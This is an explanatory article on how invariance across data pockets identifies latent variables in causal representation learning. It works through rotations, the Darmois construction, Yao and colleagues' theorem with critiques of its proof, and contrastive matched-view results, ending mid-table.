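# How invariance across datasets can identify latent causal variables without a causal model

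## Why can one dataset not reveal the variables behind it?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover a few hidden quantities, and the causal relations among them, from large measurements such as images, recordings or gene-expression counts. These hidden quantities, called latent variables, help produce the data, but nobody measures them. A photograph consists of millions of pixel values, yet the difference between one photograph and the next may depend on only a few facts about the object and its lighting. Recovering latent variables is difficult because very different sets of them can produce exactly the same data, so a model that fits the data perfectly may still have the wrong variables.

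In a simple example, two numbers determine each photograph in a collection of pictures of objects: the object's shape, z1 (say, its height relative to its width), and the lighting, z2 (say, the strength of the lamp). The mixing function f is the unknown process that turns these numbers into pixels, so a photograph is x = f(z1, z2). A researcher who has the photographs, but neither f nor the two numbers, trains an encoder g, usually a neural network, to take a photograph and return estimates ẑ1 and ẑ2. Like most work in the field, *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) assumes that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse on the photographs it can produce. This assumption makes the problem easier, because two different settings of shape and lighting never give the same picture. Each photograph therefore contains enough information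 to work out both numbers, and the only difficulty is that f is unknown.

### What counts as recovery

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. They give a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is zero or more and "tails" otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No algorithm can tell these two settings apart from any number of tosses, because the model gives both the same distribution of heads and tails.

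We can't expect to recover latent variables exactly, because the photographs don't determine whether to measure the lamp on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, or which of the two variables to list first. Researchers therefore aim for recovery up to a stated ambiguity, and they differ in how much ambiguity they accept. Yao and colleagues set out four levels. Below, z is the list of true latent variables, ẑ is the encoder's output, A is a group of latent variables and P is a reordering.

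| Level | Formula | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Block | ẑ_A = h(z_A), with h smooth and smoothly invertible | Any smooth, reversible mixing inside the group |
| Block-affine | ẑ_A = D z_A + b, with D an invertible matrix | Linear mixing inside the group, and a shift |
| Element-wise | ẑ = P (h1(z1), …, hN(zN)), each h smooth and smoothly invertible | The order of the variables and the scale of each, which may be curved |
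| Affine, up to permutation and scaling | ẑ = Λ P z + b, with Λ diagonal and without zeros on the diagonal | The order, and the unit and zero point of each variable |

The affine level in the last row is the strongest. It implies both element-wise and block-affine identifiability, and either of these implies block-identifiability. Element-wise and block-affine identifiability do not imply each other. For example, an encoder that returns z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 is affine on the pair but mixes the two variables. An encoder that returns z1³ + z1 and z2 separates them, but its first output is a nonlinear function of z1.

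If shape consists of two numbers, height and width, an encoder that returns the object's area and its height-to-width ratio block-identifies shape, because its outputs contain everything about height and width and nothing about the lamp. Block-identifying a group of latent variables is informative only if the group leaves some out, since every smoothly reversible encoder block-identifies the full set. Yao and colleagues also show how to get from a weaker level of identifiability to a stronger one. Element-wise recovery follows when each latent variable forms its own block, and the affine versions follow if the mixing function and the learned function that reverses the encoder are both polynomials of the same finite degree.

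### Two Gaussian variables and a rotation

Suppose that shape and lighting are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (z1, z2) from the origin. Now rotate the point by an angle θ:

z1′ = z1 cos θ − z2 sin θ

z2′ = z1 sin θ + z2 cos θ

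A rotation preserves distances and areas, so the new pair has the same density as the old one, and its variables are again independent standard Gaussians. We can define a second mixing function f′ that undoes the rotation and then applies f. Then f′(z1′, z2′) = f(z1, z2), so every photograph is unchanged.

At 45° the new variables are (z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2, each an equal blend of shape and lamp. Turning up the lamp alone changes both of them. No statistic of the photographs can be used to tell the original pair from this one, and since any angle is allowed, there are infinitely many such pairs.

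Statisticians have known this problem for decades as "factor rotation" in factor analysis, which explains many measured features by a few underlying factors. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write the model as x = Bz + ε, where x is the measured features, z the factors, B a matrix of weights and ε noise. For any rotation of z, a counter-rotation of B leaves x unchanged.

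One remedy is to assume that the latent variables are not Gaussian. If z1 and z2 are independent and uniform, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° stands it on a corner, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other towards the middle. Independent component analysis relies on this. When the mixing is linear, the latent variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, searching for independent components recovers the latent variables up to order and scale. The textbook example is separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones.

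### Why nonlinear mixing defeats the remedy

Pixel values do not depend linearly on shape or light, and when the mixing can be any nonlinear function, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to identify the variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct families of them. Hyvärinen's annotated list, *Publications*, summarizes the 1999 journal paper as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure.

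The construction behind this goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952 and is short enough to follow by hand. Take two observed quantities x1 and x2, and keep x1 as it is. Replace x2 by its rank among all the cases that have the same x1:

y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1)

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x1, so y2 is independent of x1. The construction doesn't use the true latent variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that it works equally well if x1 is first replaced with some other function of x1 and x2, so almost any function of the data can pass for an independent component.

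*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a second construction, which extends the rotation to independent variables that are not Gaussian. The construction converts each latent variable to its percentile and each percentile to the Gaussian value at that percentile, rotates the Gaussian values, and then reverses the two conversions. Applied to two uniform variables, it produces two new uniform variables, so the square remains a square, but each new variable is a blend of both old ones.

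Machine-learning researchers met the same obstacle when they pursued disentanglement, in which each coordinate of a learned representation follows a single factor behind the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved an impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps that leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. Suppose a method learns a representation from photographs that separates shape from lighting perfectly. A second model, whose latent variables each mix shape and lighting, produces the same photographs, and relative to that model the representation is entangled. Since the method uses only the photographs, it cannot determine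 which model is correct. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extends the point to infinite data, so more photographs would not help.

The same team also trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team found no reliable way to pick the good models without the true labels.

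These results apply when the mixing function can be any smooth, reversible function, but Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure a method could exploit. Moran and Aragam describe two ways to overcome this limitation: restrict the form of the model, or get richer data from different environments. Environments are conditions of data collection, each with its own distribution of latent variables.

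The first way can sometimes recover latent variables from one dataset even when they are dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that this is possible if a small change in one variable always moves the data at right angles to a small change in any other. The proof also requires every combination of values to be possible, along with a more technical condition on what happens when several variables change together. Photographs may not meet these conditions, because shape and lamp both alter the shadows, so their effects on the pixels probably overlap. Gaussian variables also remain a problem, since the theorem for independent variables still allows at most one of them to be Gaussian.

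### Latent variables that cause one another

So far shape and lighting have been independent. Suppose instead that the photographer adjusts the lamp to suit the object, and that the camera then sets its exposure, z3, by the light. A structural causal model describes such a system with one equation per variable. Each equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of one another:

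z1 = m1(u1), z2 = m2(z1, u2), z3 = m3(z2, u3)

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here z1 → z2 → z3, and cannot contain loops. The joint density is the product of each variable's density given its direct causes, here p(z1) p(z2 | z1) p(z3 | z2).

An intervention changes how one of these variables is generated. If the photographer starts setting the lamp at random, the factor p(z2 | z1) is replaced by a new p̃(z2), which doesn't depend on the object. This is called a perfect (or hard) intervention because it removes the object's influence on the lamp. If a new photographer still looks at the object but sets the lamp differently, the new factor is p̃(z2 | z1) and the intervention is imperfect. In both cases, the distribution of shapes and the rule by which the camera responds to light stay the same. The distribution of exposures will usually shift because the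 light has changed.

If the mixing function is unrestricted, one dataset cannot show that the arrows exist. The three equations turn the independent noises u1, u2 and u3 into z1, z2 and z3, and f turns those into a photograph. If the equations are smoothly reversible, combining the two steps gives another valid mixing function. Its latent variables are the noises, whose causal graph has no arrows.

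Researchers still want the causal variables for practical reasons. A model that had separated shape, lamp and exposure could predict the effect of an untried lighting change, and a classifier that relied on shape alone should keep working in a new studio. Moran and Aragam describe an example from biology, where experimenters use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt single genes and then record the activity of many genes in each cell. The latent variables there might be gene programmes, which are sets of genes that act together. Intervening on a pixel is rarely meaningful, so researchers hope to find the level of description at which interventions make sense.

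Researchers usually sort causal questions into the three layers of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Observational questions concern P(y | x), what observing x indicates about y. Interventional questions concern P(y | do(x)), what happens to y if someone sets x. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had x been different. As *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) recounts, answering a question from a higher layer with data from a lower one generally requires further assumptions.

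Researchers therefore classified methods by the data they need. A single collection of photographs is observational data. Adding a second collection, taken with the lamp set at random, makes the data interventional. Pairs of photographs of the same object that differ only in the lamp and whatever it affects are counterfactual data. Yao and colleagues object that many settings do not fit these categories. For example, a video may show someone acting on part of a scene. The action is not an ordinary intervention, because the noise is not redrawn. The frames before and after it are not a counterfactual pair either, because the rest of the scene keeps changing on its own.

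Under any of these labels, the researcher has more than one data pocket, a subset of the data that shares a stated property with another subset. A second pocket can supply what the first one lacked. Go back to the two independent Gaussians, and add a second collection of photographs in which the lamp varies more, so that z2 has variance 4 while shape keeps its old distribution. The rotated variable z1′ has variance 1 in the first collection. In the second it has variance

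cos² θ + 4 sin² θ = 1 + 3 sin² θ,

which equals 1 only when θ is 0° or 180°. A researcher who knows just that shape has the same distribution in both collections can discard every other angle, and is left with shape itself, up to its sign. Why the lamps differ does not enter into it. The calculation deals only with rotations, however, and the nonlinear blends are far more numerous; the invariance theorem of Yao and colleagues is meant to exclude those as well.

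## What exactly is the claim that invariance identifies latent variables?

The calculation with two lamps relied on one kind of sameness, an unchanged distribution of shapes. Yao and colleagues generalise the idea. In their 2024 NeurIPS workshop version, they write that "equivalence classes across different 'data pockets' that are not necessarily causal" guide recovery, and that, with minor exceptions, a researcher has to know these relations in advance. In the 2025 ICLR version, they refer instead to "invariance principles that are not necessarily causal", and in the main text they now describe the relations as often known in advance. Both versions contain the same theorem and the same claim that 30 existing identification results are special cases of it.

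In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use the phrase "invariance principle" differently. They assume that the function that turns independent sources into observed variables stays fixed across environments, while the distributions of the sources change. Yao and colleagues also assume a fixed mixing function when they discuss environments, but their theorem uses invariance in the latent variables themselves.

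### Sameness as an equivalence relation

An equivalence relation is a rule for counting things as the same. Everything is the same as itself, if a is the same as b then b is the same as a, and if a is the same as b and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c. Any such rule sorts things into classes that don't overlap. For example, "has the same sign" sorts the nonzero numbers into positive and negative. Mathematicians call the set of classes the quotient. Yao and colleagues use the term "invariance property" for the map ι that sends each thing to its class, so ι(a) = ι(b) exactly when a and b are equivalent. Under "has the same sign", ι keeps only a number's sign, while under the strictest relation, where each number is equivalent only to itself, it keeps the number.

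Now let z and z̃ be the latent variables behind two data pockets, with N variables in each, and let A be a block of |A| of them. The pockets are non-trivially invariant on A if two conditions hold:

(i) ι(z_A) = ι(z̃_A);

(ii) for any smooth functions h1 and h2 that take all N latent variables and return |A| numbers, ι(h1(z)) ≠ ι(h2(z̃)) whenever either function depends on a variable outside A.

Condition (i) states the shared property. Condition (ii), the non-triviality condition, requires that any candidate for the block that depends even slightly on a variable outside it violate this property. The two-lamp calculation checked this for rotations of shape and lighting, but condition (ii) requires it for every smooth function.

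Yao and colleagues write the definition for vectors, so ι compares two lists of |A| numbers. But when they turn to environments, they let ι return the probability density of z_A, and a single vector has no density. Condition (ii) also cannot hold for individual vectors. If the lamp has strength 3 in one photograph and 5 in another, the functions z2 − 3 and z̃2 − 5 are both zero even though they depend on the lamp. The relation therefore has to compare random variables, or their distributions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, state the principle in a form that allows this. They choose a statistic S_A of the block to suit the problem, such as its values or its marginal distribution, and penalise the difference between S_A in one pocket and S_A in the other.

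Once ι compares distributions, condition (ii) needs a further change. In the lamp example, z2 has variance 1 in one collection and 4 in the other, so z2 and z̃2/2 have the same distribution, although neither contains information about shape. This is a counterexample to condition (ii) as written, because h1 and h2 may differ. For environments, the condition only makes sense with h1 = h2, which means using one encoder for both collections. Even then, the condition is strong, since many different quantities can share a distribution.

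### What the theorem needs

There are K data pockets x¹, …, x^K. Each arises from its own latent variables through a mixing function, x^k = f_k(z^k), which is smoothly reversible as before. Several invariance properties may hold at once, each with its own block of latent variables.

For each invariance, the researcher must know which pockets of data share it. At least two must share it, since one pocket leaves nothing to compare. Suppose there are three pockets, each a collection of photographs. Pockets 1 and 2 have the same distribution of shapes, and pockets 1 and 3 have the same distribution of lamp strengths. The researcher has to know both facts. According to Yao and colleagues, the researcher doesn't need to write out ι explicitly as long as they know which pockets share each invariance. In practice, the kind of invariance matters too, because making two values agree requires a different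 loss from making two distributions agree.

Each pocket has an encoder g_k, and encoders can share parameters when the pockets contain the same kind of data. A selector φ is a list of zeros and ones that picks the coordinates of the encoder's output meant for a given block. With two latent variables, the selector (1, 0) could pick the first output for shape and (0, 1) the second for the lamp. The number of ones equals the size of the block, so the researcher normally also has to know that size. Some methods don't need it because they reward sparse or shared codes instead. The selected code, written φ ⊘ g(x), is the part of the encoder's output that the selector keeps.

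Training must then satisfy two constraints. The invariance constraint is

ι(φ ⊘ g_k(x^k)) = ι(φ′ ⊘ g_k′(x^k′))

for every two pockets k and k′ that share the invariance, where φ and φ′ are their selectors. In the example, the first output must have the same distribution in collections 1 and 2, and the second output must have the same distribution in collections 1 and 3.

An encoder that returns zero for every photograph satisfies this perfectly, which is why the theorem also needs sufficiency. The sufficiency constraint is

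I(z_A, φ ⊘ g_k(x^k)) = H(z_A),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. We can't take the equation literally for continuous variables, because the mutual information between a variable and a perfect copy of it is infinite, while the differential entropy that Yao and colleagues use for H is usually finite. What they intend is that z_A can be worked out from the selected code.

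Methods approximate sufficiency in different ways. An autoencoder trains a second network to rebuild the photograph from the code. Normalizing flows, which are reversible networks, maximise the likelihood of the data. Many self-supervised methods maximise the entropy of the code, which stops it from collapsing to a single point. Some methods add the invariance penalty to the same loss, while others train for sufficiency first and impose invariance afterwards.

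The choice of sufficiency term seems to matter a good deal. Li and colleagues separate a training objective into a task component, which fixes what information the representation must preserve, and a constraint component, which fixes the representation's structure. On the CausalVerse benchmark, they paired several tasks, including reconstruction, contrastive learning and masked prediction, with different causal constraints. How well a constraint worked depended strongly on the task.

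Training can push an encoder towards both constraints, but it cannot make non-triviality hold, because that depends on the latent variables and how they differ between pockets. If a researcher wrongly assumes non-triviality, both losses may fall to zero even though the encoder has learned the wrong variables.

### The theorem and its proof

Yao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that any smooth encoders and selectors satisfying both constraints block-identify every invariant block, provided that the pockets arise as described, the researcher knows which pockets share each invariance, and every invariance is non-trivial. In symbols, φ ⊘ g_k(x^k) = h(z_A) for some smooth h with a smooth inverse. In the example with three collections, this is element-wise recovery because shape and lamp are separate blocks.

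The proof has three steps.

**A solution exists.** Let each encoder be the true inverse f_k⁻¹, which returns the latent variables, and let the selector pick the coordinates in A. The selected code is then z_A, which satisfies the invariance constraint by condition (i) and discards nothing.

**The code depends only on the block.** For any encoders and selectors that satisfy the invariance constraint, composing the mixing function, the encoder and the selector gives a smooth function h_k = φ ⊘ (g_k ∘ f_k) from a photograph's latent variables to its selected code. This function exists, although we can't write it down because f_k is unknown. The invariance constraint gives ι(h_k(z^k)) = ι(h_k′(z^k′)). If either function depended on a variable outside A, non-triviality would make the two sides differ, so both depend only on variables in A.

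**The code retains the whole block.** By sufficiency, z_A can be recovered from the selected code. The code is therefore a function of z_A alone that loses no information about it.

The middle step of the proof only restates non-triviality, condition (ii). The condition rules out any function that preserves the invariance and also depends on an outside variable, so the proof concludes that a function that preserves the invariance depends on no outside variable. This makes the theorem very general, but it leaves out the hard part of most identifiability proofs. To apply the theorem to a new kind of data, someone must first show that no smooth function of both inside and outside variables preserves the invariance. I think presenting 30 results as special cases is a claim about what they have in common, and each result still needs its own proof.

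Yao and colleagues compare non-triviality with interventional discrepancy, a common assumption in work on interventions. It requires the log-density of the changed variable to have a different slope before and after the change at almost every value. The two lamps meet this requirement because the slopes are −z2 and −z2/4, which agree only at zero. Yao and colleagues argue that the two conditions are violated together, but their argument has a gap. They suppose that the slopes agree over some interval and conclude that the distributions match there. Equal slopes only guarantee that the two densities are proportional on the interval, and they don't constrain the densities outside it. The comparison helps explain what non-triviality is for, but it doesn't let a researcher check one condition by checking the other.

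The statement of the theorem also needs two small corrections. First, it must require the encoder to have a smooth inverse, because it concludes that h is smoothly invertible. An encoder that returns z1³ is smooth and loses no information, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero. Second, the theorem states that recovery holds in every pocket, but the proof covers only the pockets that share the invariance in question. Recovery in the other pockets depends on using the same encoder there.

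### An invariance that is too weak

Yao and colleagues show with a small example why they need condition (ii). Suppose the mixing function changes nothing, so that the researcher observes z1 and z2 directly, and suppose the only thing known to be shared is whether z1 is greater than zero:

ι(z1) = 1 if z1 > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an encoder returns (z1 + z2, z2), and the first output is selected as the code for z1. The encoder is invertible, since subtracting the second output from the first recovers z1. Whenever z1 + z2 is positive in both pockets, the code passes the test even though it blends the two variables. In the paper, this applies only to some values. But if shape is a height-to-width ratio and lighting is the strength of a lamp, both are always positive, so the blend always passes. Being positive can't identify shape, because too many other quantities are also positive.

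The same thing can happen with less obvious facts. If a researcher knows only that shape has the same mean in two collections, and the lamp happens to have the same mean in both, then so does z1 + z2. Whether an invariance is trivial therefore depends on both the invariance itself and how the variant latents (the latent variables to which no known invariance applies) are distributed.

### What must the encoder keep?

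The example with the sign raises a difficulty about sufficiency. Yao and colleagues write that the encoder (z1 + z2, z2) satisfies the sufficiency constraint. The whole encoder does keep all the information, but the formal constraint concerns the selected code, and z1 + z2 alone doesn't determine z1. The paper thus uses "sufficiency" to mean both that the selected code retains the block and that the whole encoder is invertible.

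The difference matters, because if the selected code must retain the block, the theorem hardly needs the invariance. Suppose the code c has exactly |A| numbers, and that a smooth function r recovers the block from it:

r(c(z)) = z_A for every z.

Differentiating both sides with respect to z_A gives Dr · ∂c/∂z_A = I, where Dr is the matrix of derivatives of r and I is the identity matrix. Dr is square, so it must be invertible. The right-hand side doesn't contain the outside variable z_q, so differentiating with respect to z_q gives Dr · ∂c/∂z_q = 0. Since Dr is invertible, ∂c/∂z_q = 0, which means the code doesn't depend on z_q. In the case of one shape and one lamp, if we can smoothly recover the shape from a code that is a single number, the code can't also depend on the lamp.

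This argument doesn't use a second pocket, but it does rely on a constraint defined in terms of z_A, which nobody observes. To check that the code retains shape, a researcher would already need to have the shapes. The constraint therefore assumes most of the conclusion, and training can't enforce it directly.

Requiring the whole encoder to be invertible is more useful, because we can measure invertibility by reconstruction error without knowing the latent variables. The invariance is necessary under this requirement, as the sign example shows. The proof still holds if the block is a single variable. The middle step makes the selected code a function of z1 alone, and because the encoder is smoothly invertible, that function must be always increasing or always decreasing.

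Larger blocks are less straightforward. Suppose that z1 and z2 form the block, that z3 lies outside it, and that an encoder returns

e^(z1) cos z2, e^(z1) sin z2, and z2 + arctan z3.

With the first two outputs selected, the code depends only on the block, and it takes equal values in any two views that share z1 and z2. But z2 and z2 + 2π give the same code, so the code doesn't determine the number of full turns in z2. The third output supplies that number because arctan z3 shifts it from z2 by less than a quarter turn. The encoder is therefore invertible, with a smooth inverse on its range, but its selected code fails to identify the block. When the block has two or more variables, the last step of the proof requires the selected code to be one-to-one in the block, in addition to an invertible encoder.

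### Variables outside the block

In the example with two collections and one known invariance, the lamp is a variant latent. Proposition 3.2 of Yao and colleagues is that the constraints don't identify variant latents in general, and the proof is another small example. The mixing function again changes nothing, and the encoder returns

ẑ1 = h(z1), ẑ2 = z2 − z1.

The first output recovers z1, as the theorem guarantees, but the second mixes z1 and z2. This mixing is allowed because the encoder loses no information (adding z1 to the second output gives z2) and the invariance constraint applies only to the first output. So the shape code must be free of the lamp, but the lamp code can contain any amount of the shape.

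In Proposition 3.3, Yao and colleagues state that the remaining outputs identify the variant latents if the encoder is invertible and the variant latents are independent of the block, and that both conditions are necessary. The encoder just described shows that these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent, each with variance 1, and the encoder returns (z1, z2 − z1). The encoder is invertible and the latents are independent, so both conditions hold. But the second output has a correlation of about −0.71 with z1, so it isn't a function of z2 alone.

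One step in the proof is wrong. Yao and colleagues infer that because the selected outputs identify the block, the other outputs can't contain any information about it. But z1 can appear in both the selected and the other outputs, and here it does.

Independence isn't necessary either. If the photographer adjusts the lamp to suit the object, shape and lamp are dependent, but the true inverse of the mixing function still returns each separately. The lamp code then carries statistical information about shape because the lamp itself does. Yao and colleagues explain block-identifiability with the phrase "all and only information about" a block, which conflates being a function of the block with being statistically unrelated to everything else.

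The proposition needs a constraint on the learned code that makes the remaining output independent of the selected one. This is enough for a single variant latent. With z1 fixed, a smoothly invertible encoder makes the remaining output ẑ2 either always increasing or always decreasing in z2. Because z1 and z2 are independent, z2 has the same distribution at every value of z1, and the new constraint ensures that ẑ2 does too. Only one increasing function turns a given continuous distribution into another given one, by matching their percentiles, and only one decreasing function does so. If the range of z1 has no gaps, the direction can't flip as z1 changes. The same function of z2 therefore applies at every value of z1, so ẑ2 depends on z2 alone. The new constraint correctly rules out the encoder (z1, z2 − z1).

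With two or more variant latents, even this is not enough, again because Gaussian variables can be rotated. Suppose the photographer uses two lamps, z2 and z3, which are independent standard Gaussians and unrelated to shape. Let the encoder return z1 correctly, and let its other two outputs be the pair (z2, z3) rotated through an angle of z1. The rotated pair has the same distribution for every shape, so these outputs are statistically independent of z1. But they are still a function of z1, because changing the shape while both lamps stay the same rotates the pair. Ruling this out requires something stronger, such as another set of pockets in which the lamps stay the same. The lamps then form an invariant block of their own, and Theorem 3.1 applies to them if that invariance is non-trivial.

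Yao and colleagues use Proposition 3.3 to explain some published results, including those for time-series methods that recover the variables an action has changed. Those results have their own proofs and extra assumptions, so they don't depend on the proposition being true. But the proposition doesn't explain them, and a researcher who wants the variant latents shouldn't rely on an invertible encoder and independent variables alone.

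### What stays the same in each setting

The framework is broad because ι can stand for many kinds of sameness. The table lists the main ones Yao and colleagues discuss. A superscript marks the pocket or the time step, and z_A is always the invariant block.

| Setting | Data pockets | What stays the same | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched views | Several observations of one sample | Values | z_A¹ = z_A² |
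| Interventions | Datasets with and without an intervention | Marginal distribution | p⁰(z_A) = p^k(z_A) |
| Interventions | Datasets with and without an intervention | Score | ∂ log p⁰(z)/∂z_A = ∂ log p^k(z)/∂z_A |
| Time series | Time steps with and without an action | Transition | p(z_A^t given z^(t−1)), with or without the action |
| Several tasks | Different labels for the same inputs | Task support | A = S1 ∩ S2, where S_k is the set of variables that task k uses |
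| Domain generalization | Labelled datasets from different conditions | Risk | R1(w\* z_A¹, y¹) = R2(w\* z_A², y²), where w\* is the true rule linking block and label |

The score is the slope of the log-density of all the latent variables, taken in the direction of one of them. Marginal distribution and score pick out different blocks, as we can see from the earlier chain of shape, lamp and exposure. The log-density is

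log p(z1) + log p(z2 | z1) + log p(z3 | z2).

If a new photographer sets the lamp by a different rule, only the middle term changes. As before, shape keeps its marginal distribution and exposure usually doesn't. Exposure keeps its score, because the slope in the direction of z3 involves only the last term. Shape's score changes, because z1 appears in the middle term. One intervention on the lamp therefore preserves the marginal distribution of the variable before it and the score of the variable after it.

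For time series, the invariant is the rule governing how variables change over time. After someone acts on the scene in a video, the untouched objects keep moving, but the distribution of their next position, given the current state of the whole scene, stays the same. In domain generalization, which aims for a predictor that works under new conditions, the invariant is the expected error of the true prediction rule.

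Some of these fit the formal definition better than others. The definition requires a property of the block alone, but the score of exposure also depends on the lamp, and the transition rule depends on the whole previous state. The case of several tasks fits even more loosely. Two tasks that label the same photographs share the values of every latent variable, including those they don't use. The block is different because both labels depend on it, so Yao and colleagues call this a soft version of the invariance between views. Methods for this case reward sparse predictors and the reuse of features across tasks, rather than comparing codes between pockets.

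Yao and colleagues list several methods that lie outside the framework. Some assume that the causal graph is sparse, and some use a property of a single dataset, such as cluster structure. Others rely on environments being sufficiently different rather than on anything they share. Li and colleagues count invariance as one of four families of causal constraint, alongside sparse mechanisms, context-dependent priors, and restrictions on the form of the decoder.

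Equality of values fits the definition more closely than any other entry in the table. It compares the block sample by sample, and a blend that contains a freely changing variable from outside the block will usually differ between two views of the same object. It also requires the most from the data, because it needs matched observations.

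## How do matched views identify what they share?

Equality of values requires matched views, which are observations that the researcher knows come from the same sample. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of an object, changes the lamp, and takes another picture. The two photographs are

x = f(z1, z2) and x̃ = f(z1, z̃2).

The shape z1 is the same in both photographs, while the lamp's strength changes from z2 to z̃2. The researcher does not know the shape or the strengths, only which photographs belong together.

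### Why agreement removes the lamp

Suppose an encoder g returns one number per photograph, and its two outputs agree on every pair. Let h be the mixing function followed by the encoder, so that h(z1, z2) is the output written as a function of shape and lamp. Agreement means that

h(z1, z2) = h(z1, z̃2)

for every pair that can occur. Even a slight blend fails this test. If h = z1 + 0.1 z2, shape cancels out of the difference between the two outputs, which leaves 0.1 (z2 − z̃2). When the two lamp settings are independent with variance 1, the average squared difference is 0.02. Training can bring it down to zero only by removing the lamp from the output.

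*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves by contradiction that nonlinear blends fail too. Suppose the output depends on the lamp. Then ∂h/∂z2 is nonzero at some shape a and lamp strength b. Because h is smooth, this derivative keeps its sign nearby, so the output only rises or only falls as the lamp strength increases through b. Two photographs of shape a, one with lamp strength just below b and one just above it, therefore get different outputs.

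A single exact pair of settings has probability zero, so a difference there does not contradict the starting assumption. But h is continuous, so the outputs also differ for all shapes close to a and all lamp settings close to those two. If such pairs make up a positive share of the data, they contradict the assumption. The derivative must then be zero everywhere, so the output depends on shape alone.

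For matched views, this argument supplies the step that the general theorem leaves out, by showing that no smooth function that depends on both shape and lamp preserves the invariance. The argument does not assume that shape and lamp are independent, so it holds even if the photographer chooses the lamp to suit the object.

### When the argument fails

The proof requires enough variation in the data. The latent variables must have a positive density almost everywhere on a range without gaps. Every variant latent must have some chance of changing between the two views, though it need not change in every pair. When a set of variant latents does change, the new values must be able to fall anywhere in some small region around the old ones.

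The gaps matter because the changes may be small. Suppose a studio has a dim lamp with strengths from 1 to 2 and a bright lamp with strengths from 4 to 5, and the photographer adjusts the lamp's strength within a pair of photographs but never switches lamps. An encoder could add 1 to its output for every photograph taken under the bright lamp. Its outputs would match within every pair and would not change with small adjustments to lamp strength, but they would still depend on which lamp was used.

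The requirement that changes fill a region is easier to break. Return to the camera that sets its exposure z3 by the light, and measure both lamp and exposure in stops, where one stop is a doubling of light. If the camera lowers its exposure by one stop for every stop the lamp goes up, then

z3 = u3 − z2,

where u3 is a brightness setting that the photographer leaves alone between the two pictures. Lamp and exposure both change in every pair, but their sum is always u3. An encoder that returns z2 + z3 agrees on every pair and contains nothing about shape. The new values lie on a line through the old ones instead of filling a region around them, so the proof doesn't apply.

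### Preventing a constant code

An encoder that gives every photograph the same number also agrees on every pair. One remedy is to require an invertible encoder. But invertible networks are hard to scale to large images, so von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove a version for ordinary encoders. They call the invariant block "content" and the variant latents "style". If the invariant block has n variables, the encoder returns n numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises

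E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term, called alignment, is the average squared difference between the two codes in a pair. The second rewards entropy, which peaks at 0 when the codes spread evenly over all possible outputs, so the loss can't fall below 0. An encoder that returns the percentile of each object's shape reaches that minimum, because the two percentiles agree in every pair and percentiles are evenly spread. For larger blocks, the Darmois construction builds such an encoder one variable at a time.

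Any other encoder that reaches zero must also agree on every pair and spread its codes evenly. Agreement prevents the codes from depending on the lamp, as before. The even spread prevents them from losing information about shape. If the output rose and then fell as shape increased, codes would pile up at the turning point, making the spread uneven. The output must therefore always increase or always decrease with shape, so it block-identifies shape.

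The theorem states the same result for blocks of any size, but with two or more variables, an even spread doesn't guarantee that the code is one-to-one. The pair of outputs from the previous section, e^(z1) cos z2 and e^(z1) sin z2, gives z2 and z2 + 2π the same code. If z1 and z2 are independent standard Gaussians, the Darmois construction turns this pair into an evenly spread code that reaches the minimum loss but still doesn't distinguish z2 from z2 + 2π. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the code is one-to-one in the block, as do the later theorems that use the same loss. The version with an invertible encoder avoids this problem because it requires the encoder's outputs to fill the whole latent space, which they don't in this example.

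In practice, researchers approximate the loss with contrastive learning. They train the encoder to make each photograph's code closer to the code of its matching photograph than to the codes of photographs of other objects. With very many other objects, InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, behaves like alignment plus entropy.

### What the experiments found

von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data, with five variables in the invariant block and five variant latents. A random neural network mixed them. After training, a regression tried to predict each group of true variables from the code. The table gives R², the share of variance that the regression explained, averaged over three runs.

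| How the pairs arise | Invariant block | Variant latents |
|---|---|---|
| Every variant latent changes in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each variant latent changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
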